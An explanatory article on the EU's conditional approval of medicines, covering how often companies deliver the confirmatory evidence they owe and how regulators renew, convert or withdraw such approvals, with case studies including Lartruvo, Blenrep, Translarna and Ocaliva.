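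There is no good evidence that the earlier date changed the outcome. The CHMP kept the 29 December meeting in reserve in case it could not decide on the 21st, and it reached its conclusion by consensus. The trial result was so clear that another week of study was unlikely to overturn it. A less clear result would have been a better test of the committee's independence.

Another complaint was that people did not know the approvals were conditional. Stella Kyriakides, then the EU's health commissioner, replied in *Answer given by Ms Kyriakides on behalf of the European Commission* that the Commission's decisions clearly described the approvals as conditional, and that doctors were responsible for informing patients about safety and efficacy. This is legally correct, but few people read a Commission decision before getting vaccinated. To speed up deliveries, the EU had also let companies leave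 the printed leaflet out of the package and supply it separately or online. Many people probably never saw the leaflet, which explained what kind of approval their vaccine had.

The EMA was fairly open about the science. It promised to publish its assessment report on Comirnaty within days and the company's trial data later. The Commission was much less open about the purchase contracts, which it published with passages blacked out. It argued that prices and production plans were commercially sensitive and that the companies were still negotiating with other buyers. In July 2024 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had not given the public enough access to the contracts, including the terms on compensation. The secrecy made it easier for people to distrust the vaccines' safety and the EMA's assessment, although the ruling concerned neither.

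### What the EU kept

The Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the compromise text of the new law, gives the pandemic as one of the reasons for reform. The reform creates a temporary emergency marketing authorisation for the whole EU. Under the Commission's 2023 proposal, this could be granted only during a recognised public health emergency, before the manufacturing, laboratory and clinical data were complete, and it would lapse when the emergency ended. The EU would no longer have to choose between a conditional approval for everyone and separate emergency decisions by 27 governments. In 2020 the Commission argued that a conditional approval was better than an emergency authorisation, so the new power is a partial concession to its critics.

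The reform also extends rolling review, now called phased review, to promising medicines outside emergencies. The EMA is already trying this out. In July 2026 it began a phased review of daraxonrasib (Rasonque), a tablet for pancreatic cancer that has spread and has already been treated. Patients at this stage live for about six months. The agency described the review as an example for the reformed law and said that the medicine would have to meet the same standards as any other. PharmTech's *Daraxonrasib Review Signals Shift in EU Drug Assessment Rules* (2026) points out that companies that use this method will have to prepare their manufacturing data earlier.

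The EMA (2026) announced its recommendation on 15 October, 100 days after announcing the start of the review. The evidence was unusually strong for a cancer drug at this stage. According to OncLive's *CHMP Recommends Approval of Daraxonrasib for Previously Treated Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), a trial randomly assigned 500 patients to daraxonrasib or chemotherapy, and median survival was 13.2 months on daraxonrasib and 6.7 months on chemotherapy. In a later analysis, the medians were 12.4 and 6.7 months, and the estimated reduction in the risk of death fell from 60% to 51%, which is still a very large benefit.

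Kret (2026), in *Daraxonrasib Gains EC Approval in Previously Treated Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer*, reports that serious treatment-related side effects were also less common than on chemotherapy (10.8% vs 18.7%). The Commission's approval, reported on 16 November, covers patients whether or not their tumour has a mutation in the RAS genes that the drug targets. Only 41 of the 500 patients were outside the main mutation group, so the evidence for them is much more limited, although their results were in the same direction.

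Rasonque (daraxonrasib) was an easier test of phased review than the vaccines, because its survival results were already public when the review started. Assessors began reviewing Comirnaty before anyone knew whether it worked. The Rasonque review saved time because assessors examined the data while the company was still assembling its application. The FDA still approved the drug first, on 26 August. The Commission's decision took about a month, compared with less than a day for Comirnaty.

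## Whether companies delivered the evidence they owed

Most conditionally approved medicines have far fewer users than the COVID-19 vaccines, so doctors and patients depend on the studies that the companies promised.

Critics complain that those studies come late, that the CHMP lets companies swap them for weaker ones, and that they often fail to answer the question even when companies complete them as agreed. The studies are often late but rarely weakened outright. The last complaint is the most serious and the hardest to measure.

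### The EMA's own count

Of the 30 medicines in the European Medicines Agency's ten-year report, 11 had moved from conditional to standard approval by June 2016, after an average of four years. Sutent was the quickest, while Tyverb, Diacomit and Vectibix each took about seven years. Companies had withdrawn two pandemic flu vaccines for commercial reasons. The other 17 medicines still had conditional approval, and none had been conditional for more than five years.

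The agency found little cause for concern in how companies had met their specific obligations. Of 87 obligations, three had undergone major changes, and the CHMP had extended the deadlines for 11 by more than a year. Companies had completed 57 of the 87. They delivered 20 of these over a month early, 33 within a month of the due date and only four more than a month late.

These figures look less reassuring when counted by medicine, because the evidence on a medicine is complete only when its last study is in. Excluding the two withdrawn vaccines, there were 28 medicines, and the CHMP postponed the deadline for comprehensive data for 12 of them, eight by more than a year. Several of the other 16 had been on the market for less than two years, so there had been little time for delays. Of the 11 medicines that had converted to standard approval, six had needed extra time.

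### The longest extensions

Adcetris, a lymphoma drug, received the longest extension, five years. Its company owed a single-arm study in patients with a rare form of the disease, and recruitment was slow. The CHMP accepted that volunteers were hard to find because few people have this form of lymphoma and doctors could already prescribe the drug.

The company behind Caprelsa, a drug for a rare thyroid cancer, received 1,735 days. It had to compare patients whose tumours carry a mutation in the RET gene with patients whose tumours do not, and it struggled to find enough eligible patients. Until it made that comparison, doctors had little evidence on whether the drug suited both groups equally well.

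With Diacomit, the company never delivered the study it had originally promised. The drug treats Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, and children take it alongside other epilepsy drugs. The CHMP wanted a randomised, placebo-controlled trial to help show that Diacomit itself prevents seizures. But the consortium behind the trial broke up, approvals were slow, and new data on how the body handles the drug suggested that the trial would probably not answer the question. The committee settled for observational data and allowed 912 more days. A trial that cannot answer its question is not worth running, but observational data are even less suited to separating Diacomit's effect from those of the other drugs.

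Slow recruitment explains four of the 11 extensions of more than a year. In another three, the company needed more patients, deaths or cases of disease progression before it could analyse the results. Replacing one study with another caused two extensions, a late start caused one, and one has no stated reason.

The agency points out that some delays arose because patients did better than expected. Xalkori's company got 1,187 more days for its survival analysis, which had to wait until enough patients had died. A trial of Tyverb, a breast cancer drug, stopped because fewer patients than expected developed brain tumours. However, low numbers of deaths or tumours don't by themselves show that a drug works well, because the patients in the trial may have been healthier than the planners assumed.

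### What outside researchers counted

Hoekman, Klamer and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics and follow-up of postmarketing studies of conditionally authorized medicines*, listed 59 studies that the EU had required for 21 medicines between January 2006 and April 2014. They used public study registers to find out when each one finished, and could follow up 34. Companies had completed 26 of those, but only 17 on time. The paper also reports that studies took a median of 274 days longer than expected, which is hard to reconcile with half of the 34 finishing on time. The two figures probably use different comparisons, and it is safer to rely on the count of studies finished on time.

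A largely overlapping Dutch team then studied how the obligations changed. *Risk factors associated with post-marketing changes in specific obligations* (Bloem, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2017) found that 25 of 79 obligations (32%) had changed by the end of 2016, mostly through a later due date. *Postauthorization Changes to Specific Obligations of Conditionally Authorized Medicines* (Bloem, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2019) found that 27 of 69 obligations (39%) had changed and that companies submitted the data late for 55%. Both papers cover 26 medicines from the same ten years, so the second refines the first but does not independently confirm it.

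Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis (2020), in *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, matched European and American decisions on cancer drugs for which the EMA process had ended between 2009 and 2013. As of December 2018, companies had delivered late, or were behind schedule, on 61% of the obligations attached to EU conditional approvals and 40% of those attached to US accelerated approvals. Only one of the ten European approvals had met all its obligations on time. Five still had open obligations, all of them behind schedule.

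The median delay in Europe was a modest six months. The American record also looks better than it was, because the researchers counted five obligations as fulfilled on time when the FDA had released the companies from them without receiving the evidence.

The largest study, *Post-Marketing Requirements for Cancer Drugs Approved by the European Medicines Agency, 2004–2014* (Cherla, Mossialos and colleagues, 2022), examined 200 requirements on 45 cancer drugs at the end of 2019, at least five years after approval. Companies had completed 60% of the requirements, 10% were ongoing, and 30% were delayed. Companies had completed 71% of the requirements that concerned only safety, compared with 51% of those that concerned only whether the drug works. They had completed 53% of the requirements for new clinical studies.

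Only 12 of those 45 drugs had conditional approval. In the same study, 24 of the 30 drugs with ongoing or delayed requirements still received permanent approval, but for a drug with a standard approval, "permanent" only means that it passed its five-year renewal. Three of the six drugs without permanent approval, including Caprelsa, had their conditional approvals renewed instead. The 24 cases therefore show that the EMA tolerates unfinished work on cancer drugs in general, but not that it routinely converts conditional approvals while specific obligations are still open.

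### Why the counts differ

| Study | Sample | What counts as late | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | 57 completed obligations, conditional approvals from 2006 to mid-2016 | More than a month after the current due date, including any extension | 7% late |
| Hoekman and colleagues | 34 studies, obligations from 2006 to April 2014 | Unfinished, or finished after the due date, according to study registers | 50% not completed on time |
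| Bloem and colleagues, 2019 | 69 obligations, 26 medicines, 2006 to 2016 | Data submitted after the due date | 55% late |
| Salcher-Konrad and colleagues | 10 conditional approvals for cancer, 2009 to 2013 | Submitted late, or still open and behind schedule | 61% late |
| Cherla and colleagues | 200 requirements, 45 cancer drugs, 2004 to 2014, mostly standard approvals | Unfinished after the due date, or due date extended | 30% delayed, 10% ongoing |

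The results range from 7% to 61%, and much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. When the CHMP extends a deadline, the EMA measures punctuality against the new date, so a company that gets five more years and delivers on the last day counts as on time.

The agency's own data can be used to correct roughly for extended deadlines. The CHMP had extended the deadline for 17 of the 57 completed obligations, and four deliveries were late. If the companies needed the extensions, between 30% and 37% of the obligations missed their original date, depending on whether the four late ones were among the 17. This is well below the 55% that Bloem and colleagues found, but very short delays may explain part of the remaining gap. The EMA counted everything that arrived within a month of the due date as on time, and more than half of the deliveries fell into that group.

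Whether to count an extended obligation as unmet should depend on what the count is for. A regulator considering a penalty should use the new date, because a company with permission to deliver later has broken no rule. But an extension makes patients taking the drug wait longer for full data, just as a missed deadline does. The higher figures, which treat extended obligations as unmet, are therefore the better guide to how long the uncertainty lasts, and by that measure roughly half of the promised evidence has come late.

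### Cancer medicines approved since 2017

*Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) followed all 26 cancer medicines that received conditional approval in those six years. The initial evidence was weaker than before. Of the 28 main studies, 26 (92.9%) were single-arm trials, compared with about half of the main cancer studies in the first ten years. All 28 were open-label and relied on surrogate endpoints, and the median study measured efficacy in about 100 patients. More therefore depended on the 35 specific obligations, 21 of which required phase III trials.

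On 31 March 2025, 14 of the medicines (53.8%) still had conditional approval, ten (38.5%) had converted to standard approval and two (7.7%) had left the market. The table uses the study's drug-by-drug data to group the medicines by whether the due date of their last obligation had passed.

| Position in March 2025 | Medicines | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Converted before the last due date | 4 | 5 to 31 months before |
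| Converted after the last due date | 6 | 7 to 15 months after |
| Withdrawn before the last due date | 2 | |
| Still conditional, last due date ahead | 10 | 6 to 44 months to go |
| Still conditional, last due date passed | 4 | 1 to 37 months ago |

Ten of the 14 medicines that still had conditional approval had not yet reached the due date of their last obligation, so the figure of 53.8% mostly reflects long deadlines and recent approvals. A conversion after the due date also does not prove that the data came late, because the EMA needs time to assess them. Sotorasib, the lung cancer drug that complicated Krazati's application, is one of the four medicines whose last due date had passed. The results of its confirmatory trial were available by mid-2023 and were marginal, but the approval was still conditional almost two years later.

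Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues estimate that medicines took a median of 4.46 years either to convert or to leave the market. Their Kaplan-Meier method accounts for the medicines still waiting at the end of the study. Leaving those out would make the process look much faster, since the ten medicines that converted took a median of only 2.6 years. The EMA's four-year average has this weakness because it covers the 11 medicines that had converted but none of the 17 that were still conditional.

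But the estimate of 4.46 years is also uncertain, because only five medicines had remained conditional and under observation for that long. The conversion of one of them, the ovarian cancer drug rucaparib, determined the median. A few more years of follow-up could change it considerably.

Health services usually have to decide whether to pay before the evidence arrives. In Spain, public funding for these cancer medicines came a median of 2.38 years after approval, and 22 of the 26 eventually received it. *The Role of Regulator-Imposed Post-Approval Studies in Health Technology Assessments* covers conditional approvals in all diseases up to the end of 2018. Results from the required studies were available for only 16 of 81 first assessments by a European network and national bodies in England and Wales, France and the Netherlands. They were available for ten of 13 reassessments, so late evidence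 does get used, but only when a medicine is reassessed.

### Did the promised studies get weaker?

The EMA made three major changes to companies' obligations. For Diacomit and Intelence, observational data replaced the original study. For Tyverb, the company pooled the results of three other studies instead of running a dedicated randomised trial. The agency also removed four obligations, three for Prezista and one for Vectibix, whose trial had stopped early.

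Regulators also added obligations. Besides the extra trial of Vectibix on its own, the EMA added a duty to check the reliability of the genetic tests used to select patients. In the 2017 count by Bloem and colleagues, regulators had added 12 of the 79 obligations at yearly renewals. Of the 31 changes they recorded, 12 altered the description of the study and 19 only moved the date. Their 2019 paper classed four of 39 changes as substantial.

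Judging by these figures, the CHMP seldom accepts a weaker study than the one first agreed. However, the counts don't measure whether an obligation was strong enough from the start, and a company can fully meet a weak one.

### Did the finished studies answer the question?

Banzi and colleagues wrote that the process "fails to improve the evidence after early licensing". According to Prescrire, they objected in particular that so few of the required trials had survival as a main outcome. Prescrire adds that 25 of the 77 were exploratory trials, which normally prepare for a larger one. The EMA answers that 25 of the 30 medicines had at least one phase III study, either at approval or among the obligations. Both are right, because a phase III trial may measure only a surrogate outcome.

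Completing a required study does not always settle whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. In November 2016 the CHMP concluded that the company behind Translarna (ataluren), a medicine for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, had carried out its required study, but that the results did not provide comprehensive data confirming a positive benefit-risk balance. The CHMP recommended a new obligation. The ten-year report mentions this, but also states that the positive balance had so far been confirmed for all conditionally approved medicines. That can be true only of the medicines with complete evidence, which most of the 30 did not yet have.

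Converting a conditional approval to a standard one does not prove that the medicine benefits patients. The EU converted rucaparib's approval in November 2022, although its confirmatory trial had found no survival advantage over chemotherapy in the patients it was first approved for. By then the approval also covered another use, so counting conversions is a poor way to learn whether the original benefit was real.

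Researchers have therefore tried to measure benefit directly. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues used a European Society for Medical Oncology scale that grades how much a cancer treatment helps patients. Only three of the 18 scored medicines (16.7%) showed substantial benefit. The other eight had no score, including both medicines whose main study was randomised. The scores are based on the studies available at approval, so they show how little was known then and don't reflect the follow-up results.

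By May 2026, European treatment guidelines gave five of the 26 medicines the highest grade of recommendation for the use that first won approval, and gave two more that grade for patients at an earlier stage of treatment. One of the five, trastuzumab deruxtecan for breast cancer, was still conditionally approved in March 2025, three years after its last due date, so a medicine can have good evidence even when its paperwork is late. But most of the 26 had no recommendation of that grade, and for most of the uses that had one, doctors had another treatment with the same grade.

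Bloem, Bot and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-approval and post-approval availability of evidence and clinical benefit*, found that conditionally approved cancer drugs start with less evidence than drugs with standard approval, but have similar evidence and clinical benefit after converting to standard approval. This is the best support for the view that the follow-up works, but the comparison leaves out medicines that are stuck in conditional approval or were withdrawn. The standard that the converted drugs reached is also not very high. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* describes 68 uses of cancer drugs that the EMA approved between 2009 and 2013, by any route. After a median of 5.4 years, the benefit was still uncertain for about half. Of the 44 uses that had no survival data at approval, only three later showed a gain in survival.

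*Oncologic orphan drugs approved in the EU* found a less favourable result for cancer drugs for rare diseases. Drugs with conditional approval, or approval under exceptional circumstances, extended survival by three months or more in ordinary care less often than those with standard approval. The sample was not limited to converted medicines, and it included drugs for which nobody expects comprehensive data. Brinkhuis and colleagues (2024) studied added benefit, meaning how much better a drug is than existing treatment. According to a summary by Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues, they found that many conditionally approved cancer medicines had low added benefit or benefit that could not be quantified. Benefit that cannot be quantified reflects a lack of evidence rather than a poor drug, and the specific obligations are supposed to prevent that lack.

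Even so, follow-up duties can produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. The EMA gave the leukaemia drug ponatinib a standard approval based on a single-arm trial and required no further study of its efficacy or safety. The FDA gave it accelerated approval and required a randomised trial, which stopped early because patients on ponatinib had more harmful side effects. According to Salcher-Konrad and colleagues, the drug left the US market for a time and returned for a narrower group of patients. The EMA reviewed the same trial data, which existed only because of the FDA's requirement, and still judged that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks.

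Companies rarely produce randomised evidence after approval unless they are required to. *Strength of clinical evidence leading to approval of novel cancer medicines* found that 40 European cancer approvals between 2010 and 2019 were granted without a randomised trial, and only nine of them were followed by one. Many of those 40 may have carried no duty to run one. A conditional approval whose required study arrives late still compares well with a standard approval that rests on equally thin data and is never followed by a study.

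### Is slow recruitment a good excuse?

Of the 26 recent cancer medicines, 15 had orphan status, and others treat small groups of patients whose tumours share a particular mutation. As Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues point out, large randomised trials may be impractical or hard to justify ethically in such groups. For example, if 200 people a year develop a disease and one in ten joins a trial, recruiting 100 patients takes five years. If approval makes patients less willing to volunteer and only one in 20 joins, recruitment takes ten years.

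The excuse is fair for a single company but less convincing for the system. Everybody knows at approval that a disease is rare, and the CHMP must already have found that the company was likely to deliver the evidence. The CHMP's guideline requires an unforeseeable reason for an extension, and slow recruitment to a study of a rare lymphoma is hardly unforeseeable when the drug is already on sale.

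Planning also seems to matter. In the 2017 analysis by Bloem and colleagues, the odds that an obligation would change were about a fifth as high when the company had planned for conditional approval from the start. They were nearly four times as high when the CHMP was divided over the approval as when it agreed by consensus. Obligations also changed less often for medicines that treated conditions with no existing treatment than for those that offered an advantage over existing drugs. The opposite would be more likely if rarity were the main cause of delay and rarer conditions more often lacked treatments. These estimates rest on 61 completed obligations and are very imprecise, so they support better planning but don't prove that it would have prevented the delays.

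In its defence, the EMA also suggests that extensions may reflect a deliberate policy of setting strict dates first and relaxing them only when a company gives good reasons. This keeps pressure on companies and means some missed dates were never very realistic. The alternative is to allow more time from the outset. Nine of the 26 recent cancer medicines had a last due date more than five years after approval. For larotrectinib, which treats tumours with a rare gene fusion, the last due date is March 2027, seven and a half years after approval. Even if the company meets that date without an extension, patients will have waited longer for the full evidence than they did with Vectibix, the slowest conversion of the first ten years.

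## Renewing, converting or withdrawing a conditional approval

Late or disappointing evidence protects patients only if somebody acts on it. The yearly renewal gives the EU a regular occasion to do so.

### The yearly renewal

A conditional approval lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it at least six months before it expires. The first application is therefore due within six months of approval. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, the CHMP has 60 days to assess the application, plus 30 more if questions remain. If the Commission approves a medicine on 1 January, the company must apply by the end of June and the CHMP gives its opinion by about the end of September, which leaves the Commission three months to decide. A company that applied on time can keep selling the medicine until the decision arrives, even if the year has ended.

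The main document is an interim report covering all the specific obligations. The guideline suggests that, for each trial, the company report how many patients have joined, by centre and country, how many have dropped out, and what side effects patients have had. The company should also estimate how likely the trial still is to give a clear answer. A clinical expert adds a statement on the medicine's current benefit-risk balance, based on everything learned since approval.

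These figures can show early that a trial is falling behind. Suppose a trial needs to enrol 300 patients in 30 months, or ten a month. If only 24 have joined after six months, enrolment will take 75 months at that rate, and the CHMP can see this at the first renewal.

The CHMP decides whether to keep or change the obligations and their dates. It also recommends whether to maintain the approval, vary it (for example by narrowing the approved use), suspend it or revoke it. It may extend a deadline only if the interim evidence indicates that patients are still better off with the medicine on sale, despite the remaining uncertainty. So when it gave the company behind Adcetris five more years, it also judged that the drug should stay on the market in the meantime.

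### Conversion and sanctions

Once the company has fulfilled its obligations, the CHMP may recommend conversion, either at a renewal or when it assesses the last set of data. It must first find that the data confirm a positive benefit-risk balance, so submitting the last report does not guarantee conversion.

If the company fails to meet its obligations, the guideline allows the CHMP to treat the positive balance as unconfirmed and recommend action. A company can therefore, in principle, lose its approval for supplying no evidence as well as for supplying bad evidence. But the threat is weak when a medicine seems to work, because revoking the approval would also hurt patients.

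Fines avoid that problem. Under a separate 2007 regulation, the Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its EU turnover for the previous year, plus up to 2.5% of its average daily EU turnover for each day until it complies. For a company with €1 billion in annual EU sales, the maximum fine would be €50 million and the maximum daily payment about €68,000.

### What the 2026 reform changes

The final compromise text of the new Regulation, which the Council of the European Union circulated in February 2026, keeps yearly reviews and renewals for the first three years, then requires them every two years. A medicine that stayed conditional for seven and a half years would face five renewals instead of seven. The change saves work when trials are slow and yearly reports contain little new information, but a problem that arises in the fourth year could go longer without a scheduled review.

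Unlike the older rules, the text also allows conditional approval of a new use for a medicine that already has a standard approval. Regulators will be able to withdraw a new use that fails without affecting the uses that are already well supported.

The compromise text would make conversion more final. A standard approval would normally have no expiry date, and the Commission could limit it to five years only on the basis of a scientific opinion about the medicine's safety. A converted medicine would therefore usually not need the renewal that is now due after five years. The agency could still require new studies of safety or, in some situations, of effectiveness, but it would have to initiate this itself. It would therefore be more important that the CHMP does not recommend conversion too early.

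A company that withdraws a medicine, or decides not to renew its approval, will have to give more detailed reasons and declare whether they include harm, lack of efficacy or commercial considerations. If it takes the medicine off the market, it will also have to describe the effect on patients already taking it. At present a company can cite commercial reasons for a withdrawal that follows a failed trial, and outsiders can only guess how much the result influenced the decision.

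Enforcement powers change less, at least at first. The compromise text keeps the 2006 rules on conditional approval and the 2007 rules on fines in force until they are repealed, though it lets the Commission write new renewal procedures.

### Lartruvo: six months

Lartruvo (olaratumab), from Eli Lilly, shows how quickly the system can work. In November 2016 the Commission conditionally approved it for use with the chemotherapy doxorubicin against soft tissue sarcoma, a group of rare cancers. In a randomised phase II trial of 133 patients, median survival was 26.5 months with the combination and 14.7 months with doxorubicin alone. The CHMP required the results of a larger trial to check this 11.8-month gain.

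The larger trial, called ANNOUNCE, had 509 patients. In January 2019 Lilly announced that the trial had failed. Median survival was 20.4 months with Lartruvo and 19.7 without it. Within days the EMA advised doctors not to start new patients on the drug. In April the CHMP recommended revoking the approval, and the Commission did so in July.

Several things made this case easy. The trial measured survival, so there was no surrogate endpoint to argue about. It had almost finished recruiting when the Commission approved the drug, so the approval could do little to slow it down. Lilly also accepted the result. Even so, doctors had prescribed an ineffective drug for more than two years, which is the risk of approving a medicine early on the basis of a small trial that may turn out to be misleading.

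### Blenrep: removed, then approved again

GSK's Blenrep (belantamab mafodotin) treats multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It received conditional approval in August 2020 for patients who had already tried at least four treatments. About a third of such patients had responded to it in a trial that did not compare it with standard treatment. The confirmatory trial, DREAMM-3, compared Blenrep with an established two-drug treatment.

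In November 2022 GSK announced that Blenrep had not done better than the comparison treatment in its trial. The median time without progression was longer on Blenrep, at 11.2 months compared with 7.0, but over the whole trial the risk of progression or death was about the same in both groups.

GSK began withdrawing Blenrep from the US market that month, at the FDA's request. The EU dealt with the matter through its renewal procedure. The CHMP recommended against renewal in September 2023 and, after GSK asked for a re-examination, confirmed its view in December. The Commission ended the approval in February 2024, 15 months after the result. The re-examination, to which GSK was entitled, took about three of those months, and most of the rest passed before the CHMP gave its first opinion.

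The Commission approved Blenrep again in July 2025, this time in combination with other myeloma drugs. In one supporting trial, patients went a median of 36.6 months without progression on a combination that included Blenrep, compared with 13.4 months on a combination built around daratumumab, a widely used myeloma drug. The earlier removal was still reasonable because DREAMM-3 had tested Blenrep on its own, which was the use approved at the time. Removal is less drastic because a company can bring a medicine back if better evidence arrives, though this may not help patients who have no other option in the meantime.

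### Translarna: nearly a decade

The conditional approval of Translarna (ataluren), from PTC Therapeutics, lasted much longer. The CHMP first refused the drug, then changed its mind, and the Commission approved it in July 2014 for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The required trial missed its main goal in October 2015, but the committee recommended renewal in 2016 and asked for another trial.

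PTC reported the new trial's results in June 2022. The trial failed on its main analysis, of boys whose walking was declining in a particular range, but an analysis of all participants favoured the drug. In PTC's patient registry, treated boys also kept walking for years longer than untreated boys in a separate study. The CHMP doubted that comparison because boys in different studies may get different care or be at different stages of the disease.

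The CHMP recommended against renewal in September 2023 and again, after a re-examination, in January 2024. Families and patient groups protested, and in May the Commission sent the opinion back instead of adopting it. According to PTC, the Commission wanted the committee to consider all the evidence, including the registry data. The committee gave another negative opinion in June and confirmed it in October. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025, 33 months after the later trial's result and more than nine years after the earlier one.

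The 2016 decision to give the drug another trial caused the worst delay. The decision was understandable, because Duchenne is fatal, there was little else to offer, and Translarna appeared fairly safe. But it meant that a medicine could miss the main goal of its confirmatory trial and still stay on sale for years on the promise of another trial. The later rounds of opinions added 18 months without changing the committee's conclusion.

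### Ocaliva: a trial that sales helped to spoil

Ocaliva (obeticholic acid) treats primary biliary cholangitis, a slowly progressing liver disease. The Commission approved it conditionally in December 2016 because it improved the results of blood tests thought to predict liver damage. A placebo-controlled trial called COBALT was supposed to show whether the drug prevented liver failure, transplants and deaths.

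COBALT stopped early, in 2021. By then patients could get Ocaliva or similar treatment from their doctors, and many in the placebo group did so or dropped out. Among the 334 participants, 28.6% of the Ocaliva group and 28.9% of the placebo group had one of the serious outcomes. The companies argued that placebo patients switching to treatment had hidden a real benefit, and pointed to studies in ordinary care where patients on the drug did better.

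The EMA opened a formal review in October 2023, and the CHMP recommended revocation in June 2024. The Commission revoked the approval at the end of August. Advanz Pharma, which held the approval, challenged the revocation in the EU's General Court, and the court suspended it within days. In November the court refused to keep the suspension in place, and the revocation took effect about three years after the trial stopped. The court dispute accounts for less than three months of that time, and nearly two years passed between the end of the trial and the start of the review.

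The companies' argument about COBALT had some merit, because switching makes a drug look less effective than it is. But if regulators accepted that as a reason to keep a medicine on the market, a company would benefit whenever early sales ruined its confirmatory trial.

### Rucaparib: converted after losing its original use

Rucaparib had two approved uses by 2019. The original approval was conditional and covered the treatment of ovarian cancer with a BRCA gene mutation after at least two rounds of platinum chemotherapy. The later one covered maintenance treatment, which patients take to delay the cancer's return after chemotherapy has worked.

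The confirmatory trial for the original use, ARIEL4, compared rucaparib with chemotherapy. Patients on rucaparib went slightly longer without their cancer progressing, a median of 7.4 months compared with 5.7, but they died sooner, after a median of 19.4 months compared with 25.4. The survival figures are hard to interpret because most of the chemotherapy group later took rucaparib, but they do not support using the drug ahead of chemotherapy.

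The EMA opened a review in April 2022 and told doctors not to start new patients on rucaparib for that use. In July the CHMP recommended removing the use from the approval. The conversion in November therefore covered only maintenance treatment, which had been tested in a randomised, placebo-controlled trial. In that trial, rucaparib delayed progression but in the end showed no difference in survival.

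So the conversion was less careless than it looks in a list of outcomes.

| Medicine | Disappointing result | What happened | Time from result | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lartruvo | January 2019 | Revoked July 2019 | 6 months | Formal procedure only |
| Blenrep | November 2022 | Not renewed February 2024 | 15 months | Long wait for an opinion, then re-examination |
| Translarna | October 2015 and June 2022 | Not renewed March 2025 | Over 9 years, or 33 months | Another trial allowed, four negative opinions |
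| Ocaliva | Trial stopped in 2021 | Revocation took effect November 2024 | About 3 years | Disputed trial, late review, court case |
| Rucaparib, original use | Under review from April 2022 | CHMP recommended removal July 2022 | 3 months from start of review | Formal procedure only |

In the two quickest cases, the EMA also told doctors to stop prescribing the drug to new patients, either within days of the result or at the start of the review. This advice probably matters more than the date of the legal decision, because it limits the harm while the procedure runs without forcing anyone to stop treatment abruptly.

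### Why removal is hard

Patients who are taking a medicine often believe that it helps them, and some may be right. The parents of a boy on Translarna can see that he still walks at 13, but they don't know how well he would walk without it, and a trial can only show the average effect across patients. In exceptional circumstances, EU law lets member states keep supplying a withdrawn medicine to existing patients for a transitional period, and the Commission pointed to that option when it ended Translarna's approval. This is humane, but it means that patients may keep using a drug after its approval ends.

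Conditional approval changes a company's incentive to finish its confirmatory trial. Suppose a medicine would earn €100 million a year and has a 50% chance of failing the trial. If the company cannot sell the medicine until the trial succeeds, a year's delay costs it an expected €50 million. With a conditional approval, it earns €100 million a year while the trial runs. A year's delay then gains it an expected €50 million, because it gets an extra year of sales if the trial fails. The largest fine for a company with €1 billion in EU sales would be €50 million, which would only cancel that gain.

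This somewhat exaggerates the temptation to stall. Doctors and health services trust a drug more once a good trial has confirmed its benefit, so success can raise sales, and the CHMP would be less willing to trust the next promise of a company known to stall. But neither effect does much to discourage stalling when the company privately expects the trial to fail.

Where the typical wait for funding is 2.38 years, as in Spain, a national health service may only just have negotiated a price, written treatment guidance and started paying for a drug when the results of its confirmatory trial come out. The health service can stop funding the drug without waiting for the EMA, but it then has to tell patients that it will not pay for something the EU still considers beneficial.

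Whether a drug keeps its approval also depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a trial finds that patients on a drug walk 10 metres further in six minutes than patients on placebo, with a 95% interval from −10 to 30 metres. The result is consistent with both no effect and a noticeable benefit, so the drug would lose its approval if the company had to prove a benefit but keep it if the regulator had to prove there was none.

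The burden of proof for withdrawing a standard approval is largely on the regulator. In the *Artegodan* case of 2002, about slimming drugs, the EU's court held that the authority must first bring solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubt about a medicine's safety or efficacy. A conditional approval was never meant to protect a company that much. Its specific obligations exist to confirm the balance of benefits and risks, so unconfirmed benefit should be enough to refuse renewal. The CHMP took that view of Translarna in 2023, but in 2016, when the benefit was just as unconfirmed, it had effectively resolved the doubt in the company's favour. It would help to have a rule, set in advance, that ends the approval if the trial misses its main goal, unless the company can show by a set date why it should continue.

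### Remedies in the United States and Canada

In the US, an accelerated approval does not expire by itself, but the FDA can withdraw it if the company does not carry out the confirmatory trial or the trial fails. The company may agree to the withdrawal, as GSK did with Blenrep, or demand a hearing. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, and the FDA did not complete the contested withdrawal until April 2023.

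In December 2022, Congress passed a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards (McPhail, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Lessons from Canada's notice of compliance with conditions policy*). The law also simplified withdrawal and requires companies to report on their progress about every six months.

The European record suggests that starting the required studies early helps but will not be enough. Most of them were already running at approval, and slow recruitment caused more of the long extensions than late starts did. A trial with ten patients enrolled counts as under way, but it still has to compete with the marketed product for the rest. The Lartruvo case suggests a stricter test, that recruitment be nearly complete before approval. This might delay approval by years for a rare disease, so a regulator could reasonably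 apply the test only to common diseases.

Canada's policy shows the risk of relying on companies' promises. Since 1998 Health Canada has approved some drugs on early evidence, under its notice of compliance with conditions policy, if the company signs a letter promising to run confirmatory trials. According to McPhail and colleagues, the policy was set out in guidance without the force of law, and an approval under it was legally indistinguishable from an ordinary one. It stayed in force unless the regulator revoked it, whereas a company in the EU must renew its conditional approval to keep it.

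The paper examines 148 drugs that Health Canada conditionally approved between 1998 and 2021. Most entered the market on the basis of one single-arm trial with a surrogate endpoint. The follow-up trials were more often randomised phase III trials, but most of them also measured surrogates. Health Canada could stop sales if a company didn't meet its obligations, but it rarely withdrew a drug for that reason or for failing to confirm a benefit. The paper also cites American research suggesting that companies regard even a conditional approval as a "vested right".

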